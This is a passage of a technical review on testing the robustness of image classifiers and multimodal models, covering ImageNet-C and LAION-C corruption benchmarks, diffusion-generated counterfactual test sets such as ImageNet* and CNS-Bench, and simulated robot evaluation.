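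The settings are extreme, however. ISO ranges from 250 to 16,000, shutter speed from 1/1000 to 1/4 of a second, and aperture from f/16 to f/5. The brightest combination produces about 160,000 times as much signal as the darkest (64 × 250 × 10), so many of the manual shots must be almost black or almost white. Average accuracy over all 27 settings weights them equally, although nobody uses them equally often. An average over ImageNet-C's severities has the same weakness. The shots with automatic exposure are closer to what a camera would normally produce.

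Photographing a flat picture also rules out some effects. If the picture shows a running dog, a wide aperture can't blur the background separately from the dog, and a slow shutter can't blur the dog's movement. A lamp beside the print brightens the paper but doesn't make the dog cast a new shadow. The dataset is therefore a good test of exposure and sensor noise, but a poor one of focus, movement and the direction of light.

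*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* also reports that choosing better camera settings can significantly improve a model's accuracy. For example, a robot that struggles in a dark room may benefit more from a longer exposure than from a new classifier. ImageNet-C can't test the effect of camera settings because it starts from finished photographs.

The dataset could also provide a cleaner check of artificial noise and brightness than any of the correlations above. A tester could darken the 1,000 original pictures and add noise by computer until they matched the real shots in average brightness and noise level, then compare how much accuracy each model loses on the two versions. The baseline for the camera's versions would be a well-exposed shot of each picture, so that accuracy lost by photographing a monitor or a print wouldn't count as an effect of the dark.

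## Are corruptions still unfamiliar to models trained on the web?

A corruption test measures generalisation only if the model didn't train on that corruption. A classifier trained on noisy pictures may do well on noisy test images because it has learned to handle that kind of noise, in which case its score is poor evidence of how it would handle glare. Researchers who report ImageNet-C scores usually leave the test corruptions out of their training data. But the list of corruptions is fixed and public, so a developer can train on similar ones.

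### Training on near copies of the test

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that leaving the exact corruptions out of training isn't enough to make them unfamiliar. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, using various alterations but never motion blur. Classifiers trained on pictures overlaid with shifted or rotated copies of themselves did much better on motion-blurred images than a classifier with ordinary training. Training on colour changes didn't help. Overlaid, shifted copies look a lot like motion blur, so the blur was already partly familiar.

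The team then measured how close each training method comes to each corruption. Write φ(x) for the features that an ordinary network computes from image x. An alteration t is represented by the average change it makes to them:

f(t) = mean over x of [ φ(t(x)) − φ(x) ]

The distance from a training method to a corruption c depends on the closest alteration a that the method produces:

distance = minₐ ‖ f(a) − f(c) ‖

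where f(c) is an average over random draws of the corruption. The closest alteration matters more than the average one because a network can learn from rare examples. When the team trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. They also tried 512 combinations of nine basic alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6.

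This led them to build ImageNet-C-bar, a test with unfamiliar corruptions. They made 30 candidates and kept the ten furthest from ImageNet-C in the feature space, including sparkles, a checkerboard and several kinds of noise. They set the severities so that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training would have about the same error on both tests. The table shows how much different training methods reduced the ResNet-50's error on each test.

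| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Reduction on ImageNet-C | Reduction on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 points | 6.7 points |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

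Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, ties with AugMix on ImageNet-C but keeps only an eighth of its gain on the new corruptions, while AugMix keeps more than half. The two DeepAugment models came from another team and had different training settings, so their reductions are approximate. Five models that don't rely mainly on altering training images served as a control. Their errors changed by between −3.4 and +1.1 points from one test to the other, so the new corruptions aren't simply harder.

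The size of the loss still depends on which corruptions are on the list. If two of the ten were removed, AutoAugment (another training method) and Patch Gaussian would have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.4% for ordinary training. Mintun and colleagues point out that a list of 15 corruptions is a very small dataset, and recommend tuning on one set of corruptions and testing on a dissimilar one. They consider ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions too similar to the main 15 for this. Some researchers now report several tests together. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), for example, uses ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar and the 3D corruptions.

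### Corruptions that are already on the web

Developers can choose which alterations to add to ImageNet photographs, but they have much less control over what appears in hundreds of millions of web images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that such collections already contain most of the corruptions in ImageNet-C. They searched LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million captioned web images, and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and compression. A web-scale model's high score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect training on similar images rather than an ability to handle new conditions.

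Finding such pictures shows that the model could have learned from them, but not how much they helped. Training on one kind of noise may also not help with another, even if the two look similar to people. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), a network trained on uniform noise performed close to chance on salt-and-pepper noise, and vice versa. Grainy photographs on the web may therefore not prepare a model for ImageNet-C's noise, although results from a network trained on a single distortion are weak evidence about one trained on the whole web.

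A more direct approach is to remove the suspect images and retrain the model. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested CLIP on sketches, artworks and other images after retraining it without every LAION image that was more similar to a test image than any image in ImageNet's training set was. Its accuracy fell only slightly overall. But *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that CLIP trained only on natural images had much lower effective robustness on artworks and other renditions than CLIP trained on the full mixture.

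These results are probably compatible, because removing the sketches most similar to the test images still leaves many others to learn from. Neither experiment concerns corruptions. An equivalent experiment for corruptions would train one web-scale model without blurred, noisy or heavily compressed images and another on an equally large ordinary sample, then compare their ImageNet-C scores.

### Six artificial distortions

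Li and colleagues instead made distortions they thought would be rare even on the web. Their dataset, LAION-C, applies six such distortions at five intensities to 273 ImageNet photographs from each of 16 broad classes, such as dogs, boats and chairs, which gives 131,040 images. The team tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds. The table shows average accuracy over the five intensities. EVA-Giant, a large transformer, had the highest overall score.

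| Distortion | What it does | ResNet-50 | EVA-Giant | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a small picture of similar colour | 28.0% | 48.8% | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image in short coloured strokes | 18.8% | 53.6% | 43.6% | 55.3% |
| Glitched | Shifts parts of the image and its colour channels sideways | 20.8% | 70.8% | 71.0% | 78.7% |
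| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 23.4% | 97.2% | 53.1% | 63.4% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with 150 to 1,000 shapes | 21.2% | 81.0% | 34.3% | 40.4% |
| Stickers | Covers the image with 100 to 1,200 patches of other photographs | 7.0% | 53.4% | 29.1% | 35.7% |
| Average | | 19.9% | 67.5% | 47.0% | 55.2% |

To check that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C, the team computed Fréchet distances using CLIP features. LAION-C was about 70 from LAION, and ImageNet-C about 40. But LAION could contain thousands of photo mosaics and pieces of glitch art without much effect on this distance. Mintun and colleagues' mixture experiment shows that a small share of similar training images can be enough to make a corruption familiar to a model. Searching for the closest web images to each LAION-C image would be a better check.

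The team also cites the low scores on LAION-C as evidence that its distortions are unfamiliar to models. Low scores are weak evidence of this, though, because a distortion can also lower scores by hiding the object. At the highest intensity, for example, the stickers cover about 92% of the object.

EVA-Giant's average is well above that of the best people, but most of its lead comes from the checkerboard and the two distortions that cover the object. The best participant on each of the other three distortions beat it. Each participant saw only two distortions, so "best" means the best of about six people on 300 images. The result is still a large change from earlier studies, in which people were far more robust than models.

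EVA-Giant's advantage may come partly from its training, which included filling in hidden patches of images. Li and colleagues suggest that this may help with covered objects, and their results for stickers fit that. The four models listed with this kind of training scored 35 to 53%, while none of the other 12 classifiers exceeded 25%. If that explanation is right, stickers weren't entirely unfamiliar to the best models. But the training doesn't explain everything, because two of the four scored only about 12% on geometric shapes. Models may also have recognised the scene from the bits of background still visible, which is a different skill from recognising a mostly hidden object.

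Training on the distortions makes LAION-C much easier. Fine-tuning a large vision transformer on more than 336,000 distorted images from ImageNet's training set raised its average accuracy from 57% to 88% and hardly changed its accuracy on clean photographs. On images with the strongest vertical-line distortion, accuracy rose from 19% to 90%. The distorted images therefore still contain enough information to identify most objects, though perhaps not information that people would use. The experiment also shows how easily someone could spoil the benchmark, and Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on it except for analysis.

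ImageNet-C and LAION-C rank models more similarly than one might expect. Across 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, Kendall's τ was 0.66, which means the two tests put about 83% of pairs of models in the same order. Differences in the models' general quality could explain much of that agreement, as they could for the street-scene models, but ImageNet-C is evidently still of some use for comparing web-scale models.

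### Realistic or unfamiliar?

Li and colleagues think that models trained on LAION have probably been exposed to all realistic corruptions, such as blur. If so, testers will probably struggle to find corruptions that are both realistic and unfamiliar. A corruption strange enough to be unfamiliar, such as 1,200 stickers pasted over a street scene, is unlikely to come from a delivery robot's camera.

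LAION-C is meant as a proxy for unexpected conditions in general, but the team didn't test whether its scores predict performance in any real ones. The scores may not, because Mintun and colleagues found that gains carry over mainly between similar alterations. Mintun's team suggests that this could also explain why Hendrycks and colleagues and Taori and colleagues disagreed about real images. No list can cover every possible distortion; *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) describes their number as "literally unlimited".

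But a test of expected conditions can use corruptions the model saw in training. A developer choosing a classifier for a foggy harbour wants it to recognise ships in fog, whether or not it trained on foggy photographs. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) argues that models for safety-critical uses should be tested on everyday corruptions. *CLEAR* (2026) similarly links each of its 16 corruptions to a real source of image damage.

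I think this reply is correct as long as the model is familiar with the real condition and not just the imitation. A classifier trained on ImageNet-C's fog formula could do well on the artificial test and still fail in the harbour. Developers should therefore keep the test's operations out of training, even when they deliberately train on real fog. A good score in fog also doesn't show that a model can handle glare, so the tester has to know which conditions to expect.

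### Corruption tests of multimodal models in 2026

Li and colleagues tested two multimodal models on LAION-C. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50.2%, both above the average person but below the best. Newer models have since replaced both, but the 2026 tests below use other corruptions, so they don't show how newer models compare with people on LAION-C.

*Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on questions about computer-generated diagrams, with and without Gaussian noise. The table shows five of the models.

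| | Clean | Strongest noise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.1% | 64.0% | −0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.4% | 56.2% | −6.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 52.7% | 50.4% | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 49.8% | −1.1 |
| Inkling | 38.7% | 34.4% | −4.3 |

Claude Opus 5 had the largest drop of the ten. Jawaid and colleagues warn against treating these differences as a precise measure of robustness. The noise was also fairly mild. Its standard deviation of 40, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255, would fall between severities 2 and 3 on ImageNet-C. Always giving the most common answer would score about 37%, so the weaker models had little accuracy to lose.

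Saxena and colleagues covered many more corruptions, testing 11 smaller open models in 133 altered settings. On MMBench, a set of questions about pictures, the models' scores fell little under compression and many changes in brightness. Severe darkening lowered the scores of nine of the models by an average of only 1.6 points, but mild frosted-glass blur lowered them by 8.1. Elastic distortion and upsampling, a form of resizing, had the largest effects, lowering scores by up to 34 points.

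Familiarity could explain this pattern, since dark and compressed photographs are common online and elastically stretched ones are not. Saxena and colleagues instead suggest that stretching or resizing disrupts the details within each of the patches these models use to process images. Some of their alterations may also change the correct answer. Inverting the colours lowered scores by 10.1 points, but the original answer to a question about a car's colour would be wrong for the inverted picture.

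A small drop can also mean that a model didn't need the picture. On MMMU-Pro, a harder set of exam-style questions, removing the image altogether cost only 11.9 points on average, compared with 46.7 on MMBench. Saxena and colleagues therefore divide each drop by the benefit of having an image:

relative drop = (clean − corrupted) / (clean − no image)

The small model Qwen3-VL-4B scored 31.5% on MMMU-Pro with clean images and 24.4% with no images. A corruption that lowered its score by 7 points would remove nearly all the benefit of the images, even though it would look mild.

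Common corruptions still reduce accuracy considerably when the answer depends on fine detail. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026), strong Gaussian blur lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about aircraft types from 94.8% to 80.8%. On true-or-false questions, where guessing gives 50%, its accuracy fell from 89.6% to 61.7%. Qwen2.5-VL is an older model, but blur is among the most familiar corruptions, and training on blurred photographs can't restore detail that the blur has removed.

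## Can image generators supply the missing counterfactuals?

Generating pictures from a written prompt seems to remove both limits of the older synthetic tests. The pictures look like photographs because the generator was trained on photographs, and it needs no scan of the object. A tester can request a beagle on a beach as easily as a chair, whereas the rendered collections contain few animals. Generated pictures also cost less than new photographs. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) reports a cost of about 643 yuan for 5,079 attempted edits with Qwen-Image-3.0, a commercial image editor. That is roughly two US cents per attempt, compared with 48 cents in wages for an ObjectNet photograph.

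A prompt specifies very little of a picture. "A dog on a beach" doesn't specify the breed, posture, distance or light. If the generated dogs differ from ImageNet's in any of these, the difference confounds the test.

### From noise to a picture

Most of the generators in these tests are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to captioned photographs and teach a network to estimate the noise. With x₀ for the photograph and ε for the noise, the noisy version at step t is

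xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. At ᾱₜ = 0.25, for example, the photograph has a weight of 0.5 and the noise a weight of 0.87. The network receives the noisy image, the step and the caption c, and training reduces the squared error of its estimate:

loss = ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t, c)‖²

To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise. At each of dozens of steps, the network estimates the noise and the program removes part of it. The prompt takes the place of the caption and influences every estimate. Early steps mostly set the layout, and later ones add detail.

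### A learned word for every class

Vendrow and colleagues found that for some ImageNet classes, prompting the image generator Stable Diffusion with only the class name gives the wrong kind of object. For example, it produced a different type of wolf from ImageNet's, and arch bridges with different columns. To address this, they used Textual Inversion, a method that learns a new word for each class.

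The generator represents every word as a list of numbers. Textual Inversion adds an invented word S and adjusts only its numbers v, leaving the generator itself unchanged:

v = arg min of the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t, "a photo of a S")‖²

The average covers the training photographs of one class. After 3,000 adjustments, S stands for dogs as they appear in ImageNet. The team did this for all 1,000 classes and called the result ImageNet\*. A tester can then use the learned word in an ordinary prompt, such as "a photo of a S on the beach".

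The last step removes bad images. The program uses CLIP to score how well each picture matches "a photo of a dog" and "a photo on the beach", and discards the picture if either score is below a threshold. The team set the first threshold so that 80% of ImageNet's own test photographs of the class would pass. For the second, they looked at sample images and chose the lowest level at which every sample showed the shift.

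| Prompt | Images that passed |
|---|---|
| No shift | 92.6% |
| In bright sunlight | 89.9% |
| In the grass | 80.3% |
| In the beach | 62.9% |
| In the rain | 48.3% |
| Embroidery | 33.0% |
| With a person | 29.9% |

The pass rate in the first row is higher than the 80% for real photographs on the same test. So by CLIP's measure, the generated images are more typical of their class than photographs are. A test made from them probably contains too few half-hidden or badly framed objects.

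To check the images, the team showed online workers grids of 48 pictures and asked them to select the ones containing a given class or a given shift. Workers selected ImageNet\* images more often than images from the Bing search engine on both tasks. Images retrieved from LAION-5B, a collection of captioned web pictures, were about as likely to show the shift but more often lacked the object. Filtering improved the generated images' results on both tasks. However, the team did not ask workers whether anything else had changed, so the study provides little evidence about confounding shifts.

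### Plates in the grass

For their best example of a confounding shift, the team prompted Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass" and ran an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on the resulting images.

| | Class name in the prompt | Learned word in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plate, no shift | – | 90% |
| Plate in the grass | 2% | 75% |
| Empty plate | – | 6% |

Most of the apparent effect of the grass came from missing food, though a tester with only the 2% result would conclude that grass makes plates almost unrecognisable. Stable Diffusion's plates were nearly all empty, even without grass in the prompt. So were the plates the team had found by web search, but not ImageNet's. With the learned word, which kept food on the plate, grass lowered accuracy by only 15 points, while removing the food lowered it by 84.

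The team then photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in grass, and offered the pictures as further confirmation that emptiness causes the failure. These four conditions are the right ones because they vary the food and the grass separately. A few photographs are enough to show that a real empty plate can cause the error, so the failure isn't just an artefact of generated images. But they can't confirm the 6% or 75% figures, because a classifier that recognised half of all empty plates would still fail on any one of them half the time. Estimating a classifier's accuracy to within 10 percentage points would take about 100 photographs, ideally of 100 different plates.

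The example also depended on somebody noticing that the plates were empty. The learned word solved that problem because food is common in ImageNet's plate photographs, but a generator prompted for plates in snow may still change the type of food or the distance to the camera.

### Twenty-three shifts

Vendrow and colleagues also used ImageNet\* to test many classifiers on 23 shifts, including changes in background, weather, lighting, colour and artistic style. They measured how far each classifier's accuracy fell below its accuracy on generated images without a shift.

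For each shift, they report the average drop in accuracy and the slope of a line fitted to the classifiers' accuracy on shifted images plotted against their accuracy on unshifted images. At a slope of 0.5, a classifier that is 10 points better on unshifted images is only 5 points better under the shift.

"In the water" and "studio lighting" cause similar drops in accuracy, but the slope is higher for water. More generally, slopes are lower for lighting than for backgrounds, with colours and other attributes in between. Improving a classifier's ordinary accuracy should therefore help more on new backgrounds than in new light, which average drops alone would not show.

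A class counted toward a shift's average only if at least five of its images passed the filter. For a shift such as embroidery, where two thirds of the images failed, the result therefore mostly describes the classes that the generator can depict convincingly as embroidery.

### Adding snow by degrees

ImageNet\* contains pictures with snow and pictures without it, but real snow ranges from a light dusting to a blizzard. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) make the amount adjustable. They start from Vendrow and colleagues' learned words and add a LoRA adapter, a small set of changes to the generator's weights:

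θ′ = θ + s · Δθ

Here θ is the original weights and Δθ is the adapter. The team trains a separate adapter for each class and shift, using the difference between prompts such as "dog" and "dog in heavy snow". The tester sets the strength s. The adapter is inactive during the first quarter of the denoising steps, when the layout forms, so the dog's position and posture change little as the snow gets heavier.

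The benchmark covers 100 ImageNet classes, eight artistic styles and six kinds of bad weather. It has 32,028 images at each of six strengths, including zero. For each starting image, the team records the failure point, the lowest strength at which a classifier gets the image wrong:

failure point = min { s : f(x(s)) ≠ y }

Classifiers fail gradually as the strength of the snow effect increases, but many fail suddenly when the cartoon style reaches a strength of about 1.5. The team suggests that these classifiers start to predict "comic book", which is itself an ImageNet class. If so, the prediction is arguably correct, and the sudden failure is partly a fault in the labels.

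Rankings can also depend on the strength of the shift. In the painting style, an ordinary vision transformer (ViT) did better than its rivals at low strength and worse at high strength, so the result of a test at a single strength could depend on which strength was chosen. In the cartoon style, the order stayed the same across strengths.

The table shows the relative corruption error averaged over all shifts, where AlexNet scores 1 and lower is better.

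| Classifier | Type | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| VMamba | State-space model | 0.574 |
| DeiT3 | Transformer, modern training | 0.610 |
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional network | 0.686 |
| ResNet-152 | Convolutional network | 0.790 |
| ViT | Transformer, older training | 0.926 |

Dünkel and colleagues conclude that state-space models, which process an image as a sequence, are more robust than the other types. The evidence is thin because it comes from one such model, VMamba. Its lead over DeiT3 is about a ninth of the gap between the two transformers, so the training method seems to matter far more than the architecture.

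### Filters that change the result

Strong adapters sometimes destroy the object, so CNS-Bench needs a filter too. To compare filters, Dünkel and colleagues had people label a set of generated images. A filter based only on how well the image matched the text, as scored by CLIP, removed 90% of the images that no longer showed the right class, but also 36% of the good ones.

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 generated images are bad. The CLIP filter would remove 45 of them along with 342 good images. The good images it removes are disproportionately hard, so the classifier's measured drop in accuracy becomes too small. Without a filter, the bad images count as errors and the drop becomes too large.

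The team's own filter combines four checks. Two use CLIP to compare the image with texts, and two use CLIP and DINOv2 features to compare it with the unshifted version of the same picture. The filter discards an image that fails at least two checks. It removes 88% of bad images and only 12% of good ones, which in the example would be 44 bad images and 114 good ones. ResNet-50's accuracy on the remaining images closely followed its accuracy on the manually filtered set, and a user study found that about 1% of the benchmark's images still showed the wrong class.

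A filter can also favour classifiers that resemble it. Suppose that CLIP and another classifier are each wrong on 300 of 1,000 good images, and that they share 150 of those errors. Both have an accuracy of 70%. A CLIP filter then removes 200 of the images that CLIP gets wrong, including 100 that the other classifier also gets wrong. On the remaining 800 images, CLIP's accuracy is 87.5% and the other classifier's is 75%.

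Dünkel and colleagues tried to prevent this by using no filter trained on ImageNet, since most of the classifiers they test were trained on it. Some connection remains, because DINOv1, which did best in their comparison of pre-training methods, is the predecessor of a model in the filter. The filter probably doesn't explain the whole result, since MoCov3, which has no part in it, came a close second (0.669 to 0.636). A simple check would be to repeat the ranking with each part of the filter left out in turn, or on a sample filtered only by people.

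### Editing a real photograph

Other methods change one thing in a real photograph, which is closer to the ideal test of matched pairs. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) automates both the choice of edits and the editing. One program writes a caption for the photograph. A language model then changes one element of the caption, such as the background, an adjective or the type of picture, but leaves the labelled object alone. A third program finds the starting noise from which Stable Diffusion would reproduce the photograph, then runs the generator from that noise with the new caption. To keep the layout, it reuses the generator's internal record of which words affect which parts of the picture.

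The team tried this on 15 ImageNet classes that classifiers often recognise from their surroundings. As a control, they also reconstructed each photograph with its caption unchanged.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.4% | 56.3% |
| Reconstructed, no edit | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Edited | 74.0% | 79.0% | 81.2% | 48.3% |

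Passing a photograph through the generator without editing it barely lowered accuracy, so the drops come from the edits. The intended change may not be the cause, though, because a faulty edit can also damage the image in ways that a faithful reconstruction doesn't.

ResNet-50 recognised a dog sled pulled by huskies but not the same sled pulled by schnauzers. A tester listing shifts in advance might never have thought to vary the breed. Changes to the background had the largest effect on average. People also rated these edits the least successful, at 3.3 out of 5, because the editor sometimes changed the wrong part of the picture.

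Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-E*, protect the object more directly. They cut it out of the photograph using a hand-drawn or otherwise known outline, called a mask, and fill the hole. They may then shrink, move or turn the object. At every denoising step, the program puts a suitably noisy copy of the object back:

xₜ₋₁ = M · object + (1 − M) · background

where M is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside. The generator thus blends the background into the object instead of leaving the hard edges of a pasted cut-out. The dataset contains 11 edits of each of 4,352 photographs from 373 classes, including many animals.

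As in LANCE, a control passes the background through the generator without requesting any change. The table shows the points of accuracy lost under this control and under an edit that makes the background more complex.

| | Original accuracy | Lost in the control | Lost with a complex background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.7% | 2.0 | 13.4 | 11.4 |
| ViT-B | 95.4% | 0.8 | 8.4 | 7.6 |
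| ConvNeXt-B | 96.4% | 0.7 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| CLIP, without further training | 80.0% | 4.9 | 15.3 | 10.4 |

Li and colleagues call the loss in the control negligible, which is fair for most of these classifiers but not for CLIP, which loses almost 5 points even though the control is supposed to change nothing. On the edited images alone, CLIP appears more sensitive to complex backgrounds than ResNet-50, but the two are about equal after subtracting the loss in the control.

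Shrinking the object to 5% of the picture lowered accuracy by an average of 18.3 points. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images scores better than the standard one on ImageNet-C (69.3 against 76.7, where lower is better), but it lost more accuracy on these small objects (24.2 points against 21.3). That agrees with the evidence from real photographs that gains on corruptions don't carry over to changes in the object itself.

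The method needs a mask for every photograph, which limits its scale, and the team found that it rendered people poorly. Like other methods that start from a flat cut-out, it can rotate objects only within the image plane.

*ImageNet-D* (2024) goes back to generating whole images from prompts, with varied backgrounds. It claims better image quality than ImageNet-C or cut-and-paste tests. But its stated aim is to create realistic images that make vision models fail, so, like a worst-case search, it doesn't measure how often models fail.

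### Changes nobody asked for

An image generator may change more than the edit requested. When Prabhu and colleagues' system changed "people" to "athletes" in a caption, the generator also changed their apparent race, and changing "woman" to "lifeguard" altered the person's apparent gender and build. If a classifier's answer then changes, the new word in the caption isn't a sufficient explanation.

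Image editors released since then follow instructions much more closely, and several 2026 tests use them. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026) applies the approach to models that label every pixel. Others edit photographs to study models that answer questions about images and explain their answers. The edits still need to be checked, and two of these papers describe useful ways to do so.

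*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) edits pictures with FLUX.2 and Gemini Image, then measures where each picture changed. For example, if the instruction is to replace seagulls with pigeons, a detector and a segmentation model outline the birds. The edit passes only if enough has changed inside the outline and very little outside it. The check allows for slight shifts of the whole picture, which would otherwise look like changes everywhere.

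This check would catch a pier that vanished along with the seagulls. It can't catch an unwanted change within the outline, such as pigeons half the size of the seagulls. It may also reject a good edit, because a new object should cast a shadow or be reflected in a nearby window.

The other check is to run the editor without requesting a change. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses Qwen-Image-Edit to reproduce photographs this way, then marks where the output differs from the original. In one example, the detected difference matched a blue curtain. Tests of classifiers could use the same control by comparing the edited picture with the unedited reproduction instead of the photograph, so that both have been through the editor.

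### Wrong labels

An edit can also make the original label false. For example, Prabhu and colleagues' system turned a typewriter into a stapler in an image labelled "space bar". In their test, 15 people rated 50 edited images and judged the original label still plausible for 95%.

Even a few wrong labels matter here because the drops in accuracy are small. If 5% of the edited images no longer show the labelled object, a classifier that would otherwise have been right on 80% of them loses 4 points. ResNet-50's whole drop was 5.8 points. For ConvNeXt, which started at 85.4%, wrong labels could account for practically all of the 4.2-point drop. The true share of wrong labels is uncertain with only 50 rated images, and a classifier may sometimes give the old label even when the object is no longer shown. The safest remedy is to have people check every image on which the classifier's answer changes,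 plus a sample of the rest, which would be manageable for the 781 images in the team's dataset.

Another approach is to write edit instructions that avoid ambiguity. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*, which uses edits to train a model rather than test one, starts from a multiple-choice question about the picture. The program that writes the instructions must choose one local change that makes a wrong option clearly true and the original answer clearly false, and must reject changes that would leave two plausible answers. The paper reports that 86.6% of its attempted edits succeeded, but a person may still need to check edits that an automated system counts as successful.

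### Pictures that are too clean

Generated images may contain less noise, blur and compression than ordinary photographs, though the evidence is indirect and comes from a 2024 paper, *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, by Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues. The paper tested classifiers trained entirely on generated images. The table shows their accuracy on clean photographs and on ten corruptions from ImageNet-C and its 3D version.

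| | Training images | Clean | Corrupted | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Real | 80.1% | 53.0% | 66% |
| ResNet-50 | Generated | 42.9% | 14.4% | 34% |
| CLIP | Real | 68.3% | 45.6% | 67% |
| CLIP | Generated | 55.1% | 23.5% | 43% |

The team's explanation is that real photographs already contain such corruptions and generated ones don't, so only the models trained on photographs learned to cope with them. A model trained on a mixture of real and generated images kept as much accuracy as one trained on real images alone. But the team didn't measure the noise in the images directly, and generated images might lack variety in other ways that make a model fragile. The study also used older generators.

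If the explanation is right, a generated test will be too easy. Dünkel and colleagues found results consistent with this when they trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV, the collection of real photographs with one unusual condition, and tested it on generated snow, rain and fog. Its accuracy stayed at about 95% up to a strength of 1.5, and even at the highest strength it was better than on OOD-CV's real bad weather. They attribute the difference to the real photographs, whose image quality, size and noise vary along with the weather. But a developer's own camera will also produce noise and compression in bad weather, so although the generated test better isolates the effect of snow, it gives a worse estimate of accuracy in a snowstorm.

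Mixing in real photographs helps with training but not with testing. A tester could instead add the same noise and compression to both pictures in a pair, using settings measured from the relevant camera. Running the test with and without this step would show whether clean pictures had made the drop in performance look smaller than it is.

### Conditions the generator has rarely seen

A generator can only draw on its training images, which may include few examples of the condition a tester needs. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how much this matters. They used Qwen-Image-Edit and FLUX.2 to add camouflage to photographs of military vehicles, trained a detector on the edited images and tested it on 303 photographs of vehicles with real camouflage.

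Edits with branches and leaves raised the detector's score by 20.1 points on a scale of 100, and edits with netting raised it by 14.4. Plain black bars over the vehicles helped less, so the realistic detail was useful beyond just covering the vehicle. This suggests that the edits resemble real foliage and netting in ways that matter to a detector, although images that are useful for training may not be accurate enough for testing.

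Multi-spectral camouflage, a covering designed to hide vehicles from several kinds of sensor, is much rarer in ordinary photographs. Without fine-tuning, Qwen-Image-Edit couldn't produce it well enough to improve the detector. After the team trained a LoRA adapter for the editor on 14 pairs of images, each made from a real photograph of the camouflage, the detector improved by 4.4 points.

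## Can rendered worlds replace trials of robots and cars?

A robot's actions affect what its camera records next, whereas a classifier's answers have no effect on the next image in its test. If the robot moves its hand 2 cm too far to the left, its camera records the next image from the wrong place, and the next movement starts from there. Engineers call this a closed loop. A simulator of one has to get the physics right as well as the images, because the next image depends on how a cup slides or a car brakes. The survey *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) also lists timing and actuation (how the machine carries out a command) among the things that can differ from reality.

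Small visual errors can accumulate in a closed loop. Suppose that flaws in the simulated images push a robot's hand b = 1 mm further off course at every step, and that a fraction a of the existing error e remains after the robot's next movement:

eₜ₊₁ = a · eₜ + b

| a | The robot's reaction to its existing error | Error after 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Corrects a tenth of it at each step | 9.6 mm |
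| 1.0 | Leaves it alone | 30 mm |
| 1.1 | Makes it a tenth worse at each step | 164 mm |

The same flaw can therefore be harmless in one robot's test and ruin another's. An agreement rate for single images, such as 3DB's 85%, is weak evidence about a task that depends on hundreds of images in a row.

### Simulated objects on real backgrounds

A robot policy is a program that turns camera images, and usually a written instruction, into movements. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) tried to make their simulator, SIMPLER, just realistic enough to rank policies correctly.

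To make the background, they erase the robot and the movable objects from the first frame of a real test video, then put the simulated ones in front of what is left. They also project colours from real photographs onto the objects that look most wrong and adjust the colour of the robot's arm. To match the movements, they send the same recorded commands to the real and simulated arms, then tune the simulated joints' stiffness and damping until the two hands follow nearly the same path.

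The team tested six policies trained on recordings of real robots. The table shows success rates on two tasks, with 75 real trials per policy for picking up a can and 60 for moving one object near another.

| Policy | Can, real | Can, simulated | Move near, real | Move near, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, fully trained | 85.3% | 85.7% | 63.3% | 44.2% |
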